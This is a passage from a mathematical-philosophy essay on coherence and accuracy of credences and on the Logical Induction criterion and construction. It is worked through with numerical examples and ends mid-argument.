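An agent who never meets a bookmaker needs another reason to care about these numbers, and one is accuracy. An incoherent agent can always change her credences in a way that lowers her total squared error whatever the truth turns out to be. De Finetti later used this error as a penalty in place of the bookmaker.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove this for squared error and every other continuous proper penalty. A penalty is proper if a person expects to do best by announcing her real credence. With squared error, someone whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she announces 0.6 and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. If the penalty were the size of the error, she would expect 0.48 for 0.6 and 0.47 for 0.65, so she would expect to do better by exaggerating.

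They show that, for any such penalty, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that does better in every possible case, and that no coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every case.

For squared error, the rival is the coherent point *m* nearest to *c* in squared distance, and the proof uses the same geometry as the Dutch book theorem. Write |*x*|² for *x* · *x*. For any row *v*,

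|*v* − *c*|² = |*v* − *m*|² + |*m* − *c*|² + 2(*v* − *m*) · (*m* − *c*).

The last term is never negative, because no row lies on her side of the line through *m*. Moving from *c* to *m* therefore lowers her squared error by at least the squared distance between them. No other rival can guarantee a larger improvement, because when the rows are weighted so that they average to *m*, the average improvement from *c* to *m* is exactly the squared distance, and *m* has the lowest average penalty. The squared distance therefore measures how much accuracy an agent is certain to be missing.

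| Credences in *A* and "not *A*" | Arbitrage profit | Squared error if *A* is true | Squared error if *A* is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.575 and 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.406 | 0.606 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 1.620 | 0.020 |

A different penalty can lead to a different correction. Hess and Levine (2024) compare several penalties in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. Under squared error, credences of 0.9 in *A* and 0.5 in "not *A*" are corrected to 0.7 and 0.3. Under a logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, they are corrected to 0.75 and 0.25. Each correction lowers the penalty used to derive it, whether or not *A* is true.

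### Going part of the way

Few people can expect to become fully coherent, so it matters whether a partial correction helps. In 2017 De Bona and Staffel proved that, for squared error and other convex penalties, it does if the person moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences. The credences in the second row of the table are halfway along that line and have three quarters of the guaranteed improvement, 0.00375 out of 0.005.

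The same move also lowers the arbitrage profit. If a person moves her credences halfway to any coherent set, each change she still has to make is at most half as large as before. De Bona and Staffel showed in 2018 that some ways of approximating coherence bring both benefits.

Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* uses such results to explain why less incoherence is better. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks her strategy needs a small change. He also uses proper penalties to measure how well credences guide decisions, and finds that a person can gain in both accuracy and guidance if the penalties used to measure them are similar enough.

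Whether lowering the arbitrage profit also lowers squared error depends on the direction in which the credences move. Credences of 0.52 and 0.52 have a lower arbitrage profit than 0.6 and 0.5, but a higher squared error if *A* is true. Even the smallest changes that bring the arbitrage profit to 0 may increase squared error if their size is measured by the largest change to any one credence. Suppose the agent also has credence 0.8 in an unrelated sentence *B*. She has to change her credences about *A* by 0.05, so she could also lower her credence in *B* to 0.75 without increasing her largest change. If *B* is true, this adds 0.0225 to her squared error, more than the 0.005 removed by the changes to her credences about *A*. Measuring the changes by squared distance rules this out because it counts every change.

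### Comparing two people

The accuracy results compare a person's credences with a correction of those same credences, so they provide much less information about whether one person is better off than another. Someone with credences of 0.1 in *A* and 0.9 in not-*A* is coherent, but if *A* is true, her squared error is about four times that of someone with incoherent credences of 0.6 and 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also coherent.

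They also point out that adding sentences to the list can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. A person who has considered more questions may therefore look worse than one who has considered few. One can still say that the less incoherent of two people has a smaller guaranteed loss of accuracy. That seems a reasonable sense of "better", but it is an assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem of Predd and colleagues.

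Becoming more accurate can even make a person less coherent. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, a summary published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Thorstad argues that past a certain point, there is often a trade-off between the two. For example, suppose a forecaster starts with credence 0.5 in both *A* and "not *A*". She finds good evidence for *A* and raises her credence in it to 0.9, but forgets to lower her credence in "not *A*". The arbitrage profit available against her rises from 0 to 0.2. If 0.9 is the right credence in *A* given her evidence, her expected squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.34.

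Chance also plays a part. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) shows that a person who starts out incoherent and updates by the usual Bayesian rule may become more or less coherent depending on what she observes. For example, an engineer whose degrees of belief about whether a machine is faulty and whether its warning light will come on are incoherent might become more or less coherent depending on whether the light comes on.

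| | Light comes on | Light stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Not faulty | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Her credence in the column as a whole | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Her only mistake is in the first column, where the two entries add up to 0.12 instead of 0.10. Her arbitrage profit is less than 0.007. If the light stays off, she divides 0.45 by 0.90 and has credence 0.5 in each answer, which is coherent. If it comes on, she divides 0.06 by 0.10 and has credence 0.6 in each, so her arbitrage profit rises to 0.1. She followed the same rule in both cases, so it seems unfair to call her less rational because the light came on.

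Luck matters less with enough data. Seidenfeld and colleagues return to Savage's problem, in which an agent knows the first five decimals of π but not the sixth. They accept that her credences are incoherent instead of changing the possible cases, and let her learn from a computation that picks random points in a circle. The chance that a point falls inside the largest square that fits in the circle is 2/π, so the results are evidence about π. She starts with credences spread over all possible values of this chance and updates them on the results using Bayes' rule.

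They prove that, with probability 1, her credences concentrate on the true value and her incoherence per unit of stake shrinks to 0. In their example, 10¹⁶ points make her more than 99.9% confident that the sixth decimal is 2. The ordinary formulas for π are far quicker, but the example shows that an incoherent person can use Bayes' rule to learn mathematics.

### Finding the nearest coherent credences

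An agent usually can't find the point she should move towards. Her distance from coherence is 0 exactly when she is coherent, so calculating the distance is at least as hard as checking coherence, which is NP-complete. Standard software can easily calculate the arbitrage profit from a complete list of possible rows, but the list may be far too long to write out.

A correction that takes less computation is possible. Dragonevskiy shows that moving to the nearest point of any larger convex set that contains all the coherent credences also lowers squared error in every possible case. The proof is the same as before, since the real possibilities are still inside the set. The agent can therefore use a test she has enough computing power to run, such as one that covers only two sentences at a time.

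Suppose a gambler has credence 0.7 that each of three horses will win, though at most one can. The two-sentence test requires any two of her credences to add up to no more than 1, and the nearest credences that pass are 0.5 each. Adopting them reduces her squared error from 1.07 to 0.75 if one of the horses wins, and from 1.47 to 0.75 if none does. Her credences are still incoherent, but they are closer to the truth in every case, and she only had to consider the horses two at a time.

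### A missed tautology and a missed theorem

Someone with credence 0.7 in "Either it will rain tomorrow or it will not" gives a bookmaker an arbitrage profit of 0.3, and so does someone with credence 0.7 in a logical truth whose shortest proof takes ten thousand steps. Becoming certain would lower each person's squared error by 0.09. The accuracy argument therefore gives them equally good reasons to change, although only the first could be expected to see what to change.

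Savage's agent, with credence 0.1 in each possible digit, does even worse. Only one row is mathematically possible, so her arbitrage profit is 0.9. If she picked a digit at random and became certain of it, her arbitrage profit would be 0 if she was right and 1 if she was wrong, for an average of 0.9. By this measure, her even credences are no better than a random guess. They are better by squared distance, which is 0.9 for the even credences and averages 1.8 for the guess.

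Relative coherence can separate these cases. The proof that arbitrage profit is a distance works for any set of admissible valuations, so one can measure how far an agent is from coherence at a stated level of logical knowledge. If Savage's agent knows only that exactly one digit is correct, her ten equal credences have a relative arbitrage profit of 0. If they were 0.12 each, the profit would be 0.02.

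Reducing this relative incoherence also brings her closer to the truth, provided that the true row is one she has left open. If she has ruled it out by mistake, the correction can move her further away. Suppose the digit is 7, but she has ruled out 7 because of a faulty calculation. Changing her credences from 0.1 in each digit to 0 in 7 and 1/9 in each of the others raises her squared error from 0.90 to 1.11.

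A relative measure also treats all the truths at its chosen level alike. At the level of truth tables, doubting a tautology with thirty letters counts as just as incoherent as doubting the one about rain. Seidenfeld and colleagues object more generally that fixed levels like Garber's don't match how people reason.

Pettigrew's version could distinguish the two tautologies for a person who has thought through only one of them. But someone who never thinks about logic rules out nothing, so her relative arbitrage profit is always 0. If she works through a proof but doesn't adjust her credences, that profit rises, even though she knows more. To compare two people fairly, one has to measure both against the same set of cases, even if one of them has never thought about some of the logic that set assumes.

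## How does logical induction replace the Dutch book?

The tests so far apply to credences held at one moment, measured against a fixed set of cases. But a reasoner that keeps finding proofs rules out more cases over time, so we can also ask how well its credences keep up with its proofs. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a criterion for this in *Logical Induction*. They kept de Finetti's idea that credences are betting prices, but replaced the bookmaker with computer programs that trade against the reasoner every day, indefinitely.

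### Prices, proofs and traders

Each day the reasoner publishes a credence for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A single program must be able to compute the credences for every day. The reasoner that Garrabrant and his colleagues construct gives only finitely many sentences a credence above 0 on any day.

The columns separate what the reasoner has worked out from what it could work out with more time. Most people can see at a glance that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with thirty 1s in the sum they have to count. If the reasoner has not counted them by day *n*, the result does not appear in column *n*.

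A second program, the deductive process, keeps a list of proved sentences. It adds finitely many sentences each day and never removes any. For example, the list for day *n* might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

A valuation is admissible on day *n* if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "if". A sentence that begins with "all" or "some" counts as a single letter, much as "*A* entails *B*" did for Garber. A valuation that makes "every number has property *F*" true and "7 has property *F*" false may therefore be admissible on day 10 but not from day 1,000, when the process lists a theorem connecting the two sentences.

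This resembles the theories of Hacking and Pettigrew, in which the possible cases are those a person has not yet ruled out. Here, a public list of proofs rules out every case that conflicts with it by a truth table, even if the table is too long for the reasoner to check. The criterion uses the remaining valuations only to value the traders' bets. It does not require the reasoner to be coherent relative to them every day, which would be a harsh standard.

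A trader is a program that produces an order each day, stating how many bets on each sentence to buy from the reasoner or sell to it at that day's prices. The order may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. For example, one trader buys whichever is cheaper of *A* and "not not *A*" and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the price difference. If the prices are 0.50 and 0.60, it buys a tenth of a bet on *A* and sells the same amount on "not not *A*". The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps 0.01. It needs no information about *A* to do this.

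Logical induction restricts traders in two ways. A trader must be efficiently computable, which means that the time it takes to write out its order for day *n* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, so it has longer to compute on later days. Its orders must also be continuous, which means that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

### Possible winnings and possible losses

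Some of the sentences that traders bet on will never be proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* deals with this by valuing a trader's bets under every valuation that is still admissible, whether or not anyone will ever settle them. On day *n*, under an admissible valuation *v*, the trader's worth is

the sum of *sᵢ*(*A*) × (*v*(*A*) − *pᵢ*(*A*)) over all days *i* up to *n* and all sentences *A*.

Here *sᵢ*(*A*) is the number of bets on *A* that the trader bought on day *i* (negative if it sold them), *pᵢ*(*A*) is the price that day, and *v*(*A*) is 1 if *A* is true under *v* and 0 if it is false. The trader exploits the reasoner if the formula's values, taken over every day and every valuation admissible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

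| What the trader does | Lowest possible worth | Highest possible worth | Does it exploit the reasoner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a bet on an undecidable sentence every day for 0.50 | Falls without limit | Rises without limit | No |
| Buys a bet on "1 + 1 = 2" every day for 0.50, when the proof appears on day 20 | −9.50 | Rises without limit | Yes |
| Buys one bet on an undecidable sentence at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on, as the price sinks towards 0 | Never below −1 | Rises without limit | Yes |

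The first trader is only gambling, because it could lose as much as it could win. The second would have lost 9.50 by day 19 if "1 + 1 = 2" were false. From day 20 that loss is no longer possible, and the trader gains another 0.50 every day.

The third trader has no guaranteed profit, so it does not make a Dutch book against the reasoner. It spends less than 1 in total and ends up with an unlimited number of bets on a sentence that nobody will ever prove. Those bets are worth an unlimited amount if the sentence is true, but the trader loses its money under the valuations that make it false. The trader still exploits the reasoner under this definition, because it risks a fixed sum for possible winnings that have no limit.

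Bets that never settle can also give a guaranteed profit. Suppose the axioms prove "*A* or *B*" but neither prove nor refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten bets on *A* at 0.20 and ten on *B* at 0.30, paying 5 in total. Until the proof appears, both sentences might be false, and the trader's net worth might be −5. Afterwards, every admissible valuation makes at least one of them true, so the bets are worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead. If the reasoner kept the same prices, the trader could exploit the reasoner by repeating the purchase every day.

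The same rule restores the half of additivity that is lost when a bet pays only on proof. Every admissible valuation makes exactly one of *A* and "not *A*" true, so a trader that buys a bet on each at 0.30 every day gains 0.40 a day, even if *A* is undecidable.

Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on logical induction, objects in *Market Logic I* that this builds classical logic into the criterion. An earlier draft of the theory did so explicitly, with a rule that let traders exchange equal holdings of *S* and "not *S*" for cash. At prices of 0.50 and 0.45, a trader could buy a fifth of a bet on each for a total of 0.19 and exchange them for 0.20. Demski concludes that the theory gives no independent reason to follow classical logic or the laws of probability. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, in which the prices of a sentence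 and its negation need not add up to 1 unless they are conditioned on "*S* or not *S*".

Demski's point is correct, and it also applies to Weatherson's bets, whose terms determined which logic the agent had to follow. The point weakens logical induction as a defence of probability theory, but it matters less to someone who already accepts classical logic and wants to know how a limited reasoner should approach it.

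### The criterion beside the Dutch book

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states this as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make an unbounded profit.

The logical induction criterion adapts the Dutch book argument in response to its critics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats Eells's complaint that de Finetti's bookmaker can exploit an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent does not. The paper takes the idea of a weaker condition from Hacking and Eells, and it weakens de Finetti's condition in several ways at once.

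| | Dutch book | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| When the bets take place | All at one time | Day after day, without end |
| What counts against the reasoner | A loss of any size in every possible case | A trader whose possible winnings have no limit and whose possible losses do |
| Possible cases | All those that logic allows | The valuations admissible on each day |
| Who may bet | Anyone, with any knowledge and any amount of computing time | Programs that write their orders in polynomial time |
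| How bets may depend on prices | In any way | Continuously |

The reasoner that Garrabrant and his colleagues construct is badly incoherent every day by de Finetti's standard. Each day it has credence above 0 in only finitely many sentences, so it has credence 0 in infinitely many theorems, and anyone who knew one of them could buy a bet on it for nothing. The logical induction criterion allows this because it applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices. A reasoner that meets the criterion would still meet it if we changed all its prices on the first billion days to 0.

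The limit on the traders differs from Hacking's principle that nobody should lose to someone who knows no more than she does, because a trader may have information that the reasoner lacks. Suppose Savage's remote digit of π is 7 and the reasoner has credence 0.1 in each possible digit. One possible trader is programmed to buy a bet on 7 every day. This trader is lucky, and Hacking's principle would allow the reasoner's price. The criterion allows it too, but only for a time. Once the deductive process has listed the digit, the trader gains 0.90 on every further bet, so the reasoner can't keep its price at 0.10 for ever.

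In one respect, the criterion requires more than coherence. Suppose a reasoner is coherent every day, but its credence in some undecidable sentence keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any single day's credences, but a trader can buy one bet at 0.40, sell it back at 0.60, and repeat this at every swing. The trader gains 0.20 each time and never risks more than 0.40, because it never owns more than one bet.

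### One mistake and endless mistakes

Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.6 in *A* and 0.5 in "not *A*" on a single day. A trader can gain 0.10 with a Dutch book by selling the reasoner a bet on each sentence. If the two credences add up to 1 on every other day, the trader can never repeat this, and its total gain from the mistake stays at 0.10. The criterion permits this because the gain is a fixed sum, as it would be if the trader sold a million bets on each sentence and gained 100,000.

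If the credences add up to 1.1 every day, the trader gains 0.10 every day at no risk and exploits the reasoner. The reasoner can be exploited even if the excess shrinks. Suppose it is 0.1 on the first day, 0.01 on the second, 0.001 on the third and so on. A trader that sells one pair of bets a day gains only 0.111… in total. But a trader that sells one pair on the first day, ten on the second, a hundred on the third and so on gains 0.10 every day, again at no risk, because each pair pays out exactly 1.

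Repeated mistakes about theorems are harder to exploit, because the trader may have to wait a long time for a proof. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although there is no general proof that it always will. Running the program on a particular input until it finishes proves the claim for that input. Let the *n*th sentence be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. These sentences are quick to write down, however long it takes to prove them.

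Suppose the reasoner's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* is below 0.90 infinitely often. Each time, a trader can buy a bet for less than 0.90 that will eventually be worth 1, a gain of more than 0.10. But buying every such bet may not exploit the reasoner, because the trader's possible losses can grow without limit. Say the price is always 0.80 and the proof of the *n*th sentence appears on day 4*n*. By day 400 the trader has bought 400 bets for a total of 320, and only 100 of the sentences have proofs. If nothing on the list yet rules out that the other 300 are all false, the trader's worth might be −220. On day 4,000 it might be −2,200.

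The trader can avoid this by holding only one unsettled bet at a time, waiting for each proof before buying the next bet it finds below 0.90. It never risks more than 0.90, and since the reasoner underprices infinitely many of the sentences, there is always another bet to buy. Its winnings therefore grow without limit, though possibly extremely slowly. If the price is always 0.80 and the *n*th proof appears on day 10*n*, the trader makes its first three purchases on days 1, 11 and 111, and their proofs appear on days 10, 110 and 1,110. It makes its tenth purchase after more than a billion days, when it has gained 1.80.

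The trader has to find out when a bet has settled, but it may not have time to compute the day's list of proofs. So each day it reruns the deductive process for a limited number of steps, and treats a bet as open until one of these runs reaches the proof that settles it. The trader will eventually find this proof, though it may find it late.

The orders also have to be continuous, so the trader cannot buy a whole bet at 0.899 and nothing at 0.901. Instead, it can buy a whole bet at any price up to 0.90 and nothing at 0.95 or above, with the amount falling evenly in between. It reduces each purchase where necessary so that its open bets never add up to more than one. Its purchases at the intermediate prices still gain at least 0.05 per bet.

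Garrabrant and his colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Suppose an efficient program could keep finding investments that do not shrink towards nothing, and that each guarantee a profit of at least some fixed fraction of the number of bets traded. A trader could then exploit the reasoner by limiting its open investments in this way. An investment need not end in a proof, because a trader that has sold everything back for more than it paid has made its profit whether the sentence is later proved, disproved or neither.

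### Pooling every trader into one firm

*Logical Induction* constructs a program that meets the criterion for any given deductive process. This was not obviously possible, because there are infinitely many traders and the reasoner has to publish prices before it knows which of them have found a way to profit. The program combines all the traders into one and then sets prices at which that one gains almost nothing.

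The first step is to list the efficiently computable traders. Because no program can always tell whether another program will finish in polynomial time, the construction lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day *n*, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows for *n*. If the program has produced a valid order by then, the order counts. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day. Every pair therefore behaves as an efficiently computable trader, and the list includes all such traders. The *k*th trader begins trading on day *k*, so only finitely many are active each day.

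Many of these traders risk large losses, which could offset another trader's winnings. The construction therefore gives each trader a budget *b* and scales down any order that might take its losses beyond *b*. Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 is already down 0.60 under some admissible valuation, and today's order could lose another 0.80 under the same valuation. Only 0.40 of the budget remains, so the construction halves the whole order. It calculates this scaling factor for every admissible valuation and uses the smallest. If the trader's whole budget is gone under even one admissible valuation, it stops trading for good.

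A trader that exploits the reasoner has bounded losses by definition, so a large enough budget never restricts its trades. Nobody knows in advance how large that budget must be, so the construction includes a copy of every trader with a budget of 1, another with a budget of 2, and so on.

It then pools all the copies into a single firm, whose order each day is a weighted sum of theirs. The copy of the *k*th trader with budget *b* has a weight of 1/2^(*k* + *b*). These weights shrink fast enough that even if every copy loses its whole budget, the firm loses no more than 2, which is the sum of *b*/2^(*k* + *b*) over all *k* and *b*. On any day, budgets above a certain size make no difference to the orders, so the program can add up the infinitely many copies in finite time.

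Suppose the fifth trader exploits the reasoner and never risks more than 3. The firm's copy of this trader with a budget of 3 has a weight of 1/256, so the firm receives 1/256 of its winnings and loses at most 2 on everything else. The trader's winnings grow without limit, so 1/256 of them does too, and the firm also exploits the reasoner. A reasoner that the firm can't exploit is therefore safe from every trader.

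### Prices at which the firm gains nothing

The reasoner has a great advantage over the firm because it can work out how the firm will respond to any prices before publishing them.

*Defensive forecasting* (2005), by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer, shows how to use this for a single sentence. In its game, a Forecaster announces probabilities and a Skeptic bets against them. In each round, the Skeptic must first announce a continuous rule for how much to bet at each possible price. The Forecaster then chooses the price, and the outcome follows. The paper proves that the Forecaster can always prevent the Skeptic's capital from growing. If the rule is to buy at some prices and sell at others, the Forecaster chooses a price in between at which the rule is to do neither. If the rule is to buy at every price, the Forecaster chooses 1, because a bet that costs 1 cannot make a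 profit. If the rule is to sell at every price, the Forecaster chooses 0.

The firm bets on many sentences at once, and its order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so the reasoner can't set the prices one at a time. Instead, the construction uses a rule for adjusting them all together. If the firm would buy *s*(*A*) bets on *A* at the current prices, the adjusted price is

*p*(*A*) + *s*(*A*), or 0 if this is below 0, or 1 if it is above 1.

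This rule raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. The theorem applies to any continuous rule that maps a finite-dimensional cube to itself, and here the cube has one dimension for each sentence in the order. When the rule leaves a price unchanged, the firm either does not trade in that sentence, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. It cannot profit in any of these cases, whichever sentences are true.

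Repeating the adjustment does not always lead to such prices. Suppose the only sentences are *A* and "not *A*", and the firm buys 1 − *p*(*A*) − *p*(not *A*) bets on each, selling them when this number is negative. At prices of 0.6 and 0.5, it would sell a tenth of a bet on each, so the adjusted prices are 0.5 and 0.4. At those prices, it would buy a tenth of a bet on each, which returns the prices to 0.6 and 0.5, and the cycle would repeat forever. This happens even though the rule leaves any pair of prices that adds up to 1 unchanged, such as 0.55 and 0.45.

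On day *n*, the construction therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm would gain at most 1/2^*n* under any valuation. It can check each list in a finite time because the firm's order contains only finitely many sentences. The search always succeeds because a fixed point exists, by Brouwer's theorem, and fractions close enough to it meet the bound. The prices it finds are the reasoner's credences for the day.

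### A sentence about its own price

All of this depends on the traders' orders being continuous. Some restriction of this kind is needed because there are sentences about the reasoner itself. For each day *n*, a method of Gödel's produces an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in that sentence on day *n* is below 0.5.

Suppose a trader's orders could jump as the price changes, and take a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner prices it below 0.5. The trader would buy a bet on the sentence at any price below 0.5 and sell one at any price of 0.5 or more. At a price of 0.49 the sentence is true and the trader gains 0.51, while at 0.50 it is false and the trader gains 0.50. The trader gains at least 0.50 whatever price the reasoner chooses. There is a new sentence of this kind every day, and the deductive process eventually settles each one, so the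 trader could exploit any reasoner by waiting for each result before betting again. If the criterion allowed such traders, no reasoner could meet it.

The bookmaker who beat every computable agent with some credence in Robinson arithmetic relied on a similar jump. He switched from one set of bets to another when a single credence passed 0.1.

A continuous trader cannot switch between buying and selling so abruptly. It might buy one bet at 0.49 or below and sell one at 0.51 or above, but its order must be 0 at some price in between. If that price is 0.50, the reasoner can choose it and the trader makes no bet. The same thing would happen with a narrower range, from 0.4999 to 0.5001. In effect, the trader can read the reasoner's prices only to a limited precision.

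Restrictions other than continuity also work. In *Market Logic I*, Demski lets a trader buy at every price below 0.03 and sell at every price above 0.03, provided that at exactly 0.03 the trader will accept any order between the two. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is more general, then guarantees that suitable prices exist.

### How much can one trader win?

The firm gains at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so its total gain stays below 1 however long it trades. It therefore does not exploit the reasoner. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the reasoner, the firm would too, so none does, and the reasoner meets the criterion.

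The same figures limit what each trader can win. The firm's worth is never more than 1, and the other copies together can lose at most 2, so the weighted winnings of any one copy are at most 3. The fifth trader with a budget of 3 has a weight of 1/256, so it can win up to 768. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit is about 3 × 10³¹. A trader late in the list may therefore win an enormous sum from the reasoner by betting on a simple pattern in arithmetic before the prices have to reflect it.

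## What does logical induction guarantee, and how soon?

*Logical Induction* proves that every reasoner meeting the logical induction criterion has certain properties, whether or not it works like the one Garrabrant and his colleagues constructed. As in a Dutch book argument, each proof describes a trader that would exploit a reasoner lacking the property. The results below assume that the deductive process eventually lists every theorem of a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

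### Where the credences end up

The reasoner's credence in each sentence approaches a limit, because otherwise a trader that bought one bet at each low and sold it at each high would exploit the reasoner. The trader's possible losses stay bounded because it holds only one bet at a time. If it bought ten bets before one price rise, a hundred before the next, and so on, it would profit from every batch, but its possible losses would grow without bound.

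The limits are also coherent. If the limit for some theorem were 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a bet every day for about 0.90, gaining about 0.10 each time. Or suppose *A* and *B* cannot both be true, and the limits are 0.3 for each of them and 0.7 for "*A* or *B*". Once the deductive process has shown that *A* and *B* exclude each other, a trader can profit every day by buying a bet on each for a total of about 0.60 and selling a bet on "*A* or *B*" for about 0.70. These are de Finetti's Dutch books, except that the trader waits until proofs have ruled out the cases in which it would lose.

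If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the limit of its probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A trader enforces this by buying one bet at 1/2, another at 1/4 and so on as the price sinks towards 0, and a similar trader sells as the price rises towards 1. A reasoner that learns only from the usual axioms of set theory therefore cannot settle on certainty about the continuum hypothesis, though it may be certain on some days and correct itself later. The limit also can't be too extreme for a simple sentence. If the shortest program that writes the sentence is *k* bits long, the limit is at least *C*/2^*k*, where *C* is the same for all sentences, but the theorem does not give the size of *C*.

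This open-mindedness extends to whole theories. A reasoner that starts with only the truths of first-order logic will, in the limit, have a credence above 0 that all the axioms of set theory are true together, provided they are consistent. A computable coherent agent cannot do this even for the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic. That restriction doesn't apply to the reasoner's limiting credences, because no program computes them.

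### Belief before proof

A simple program could also become certain of every theorem by giving each sentence credence 0 until a proof appears and credence 1 from then on. The more interesting results about logical induction concern what the reasoner believes before a proof appears.

If an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, the reasoner's credence on day *n* in the *n*th theorem tends to 1, however long the proofs take. In the earlier example, the *n*th sentence is the claim that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. If the proof of the *n*th claim appears on day 2^*n*, the hundredth claim isn't proved until about day 10³⁰. The reasoner still learns to be nearly certain of each claim on the day it is written down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced bets, one at a time, and wait for the proofs.

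Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could start to trust the next one before checking it.

The reasoner also learns to keep up with two theorems a day, so the pace of one a day is not important. A program can list the even-numbered theorems and the odd-numbered ones separately, just as efficiently, and the reasoner learns to keep up with each list.

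The reasoner learns relations between sentences in the same way. It may have no idea whether the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*, but on day *n* its credences in the three answers add up to nearly 1. Exactly one answer is right, so if the total kept straying from 1, a trader could profit by buying or selling one bet on each. Similarly, if exactly three of seven sentences are true, the credences come to add up to about 3. Garber had complained that Hacking's theory leaves too little of this structure. Logical induction restores it, but only in the long run and only for patterns that an efficient program can list.

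### Savage's digit again

Some lists of sentences have no pattern to learn. Let the *n*th sentence say that π has a 7 at a certain position, with the positions growing so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day *n*. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the reasoner's own prices, can pick out an endless part of the list in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the reasoner's credence on day *n* in the *n*th sentence tends to 0.1. If that credence kept falling to 0.08, a trader could each time pay 0.08 for a bet that pays 1 if the digit is 7, with a cap on how many bets were unsettled at once. A tenth of the bets would win, so the trader would gain 0.02 per bet on average.

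Hacking's theory permits Savage's agent to have credence 0.1 in each possible value of a digit of π, but it also permits 0.91 in one value and 0.01 in each of the others. Logical induction favours equal credences, but only over an endless series of such digits, and it allows any credence for a single digit. The result also assumes that the digits have no usable pattern. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) did not know whether anyone could guess the *n*th digit of π better than chance in a time that grows more slowly than *n*.

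A related theorem concerns calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Take a list of sentences that the theory can decide, and suppose the reasoner's credence in the *n*th sentence on day *n* is about 0.8 infinitely often. If the proportion of truths among the sentences given that credence converges, its limit is about 0.8. If the limit were 0.9, a trader could buy bets on all of those sentences and gain about 0.10 per bet on average.

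The proportion of true sentences doesn't always settle. *Logical Induction* describes a list divided into groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on the parity of a remote digit of π. A credence of 0.5 in every sentence is sensible, but whenever a group turns out true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true by the end of that group, because it is more than nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined. For lists like this, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes close to the credences again and again, so a good reasoner can look badly calibrated most of the time.

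For each day *n*, there is a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's own credence in it that day is below 0.5. The reasoner can handle even these sentences, and its credence in them tends to 0.5 as *n* grows. If the credence were 0.4 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true and a trader could gain 0.60 on each by buying. A trader could gain as much by selling if the credence were 0.6 on infinitely many days, because those sentences would be false.

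### No computable deadline

*Logical Induction* gives no figure for the running time of its algorithm. It calls the running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions, and elsewhere "abysmal". The algorithm is slow because it has so many possibilities to search. If the firm's order for the day contains 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false under which the firm must not gain too much. Even with prices limited to whole cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ lists of prices to try.

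A faster computer would help with that, but it wouldn't reduce the number of days the reasoner needs. No program can take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the credence stays within that margin of its limit. Such a program would make every limit computable, since one could run the reasoner past that day and read off the credence. But the limits are coherent and give the axioms of Robinson arithmetic credence 1, and no program can compute credences with both properties.

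One might settle for less and ask only about theorems. Suppose a program names a day for every sentence and margin, and its answer has to be right only when the sentence is a theorem, in which case the credence stays above 1 minus the margin from that day on. *Logical Induction* proves that this is impossible too. Given any sentence, one could run two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of the sentence.
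- The second looks for a margin, and a day later than the one named for it, on which the credence is no higher than 1 minus the margin.

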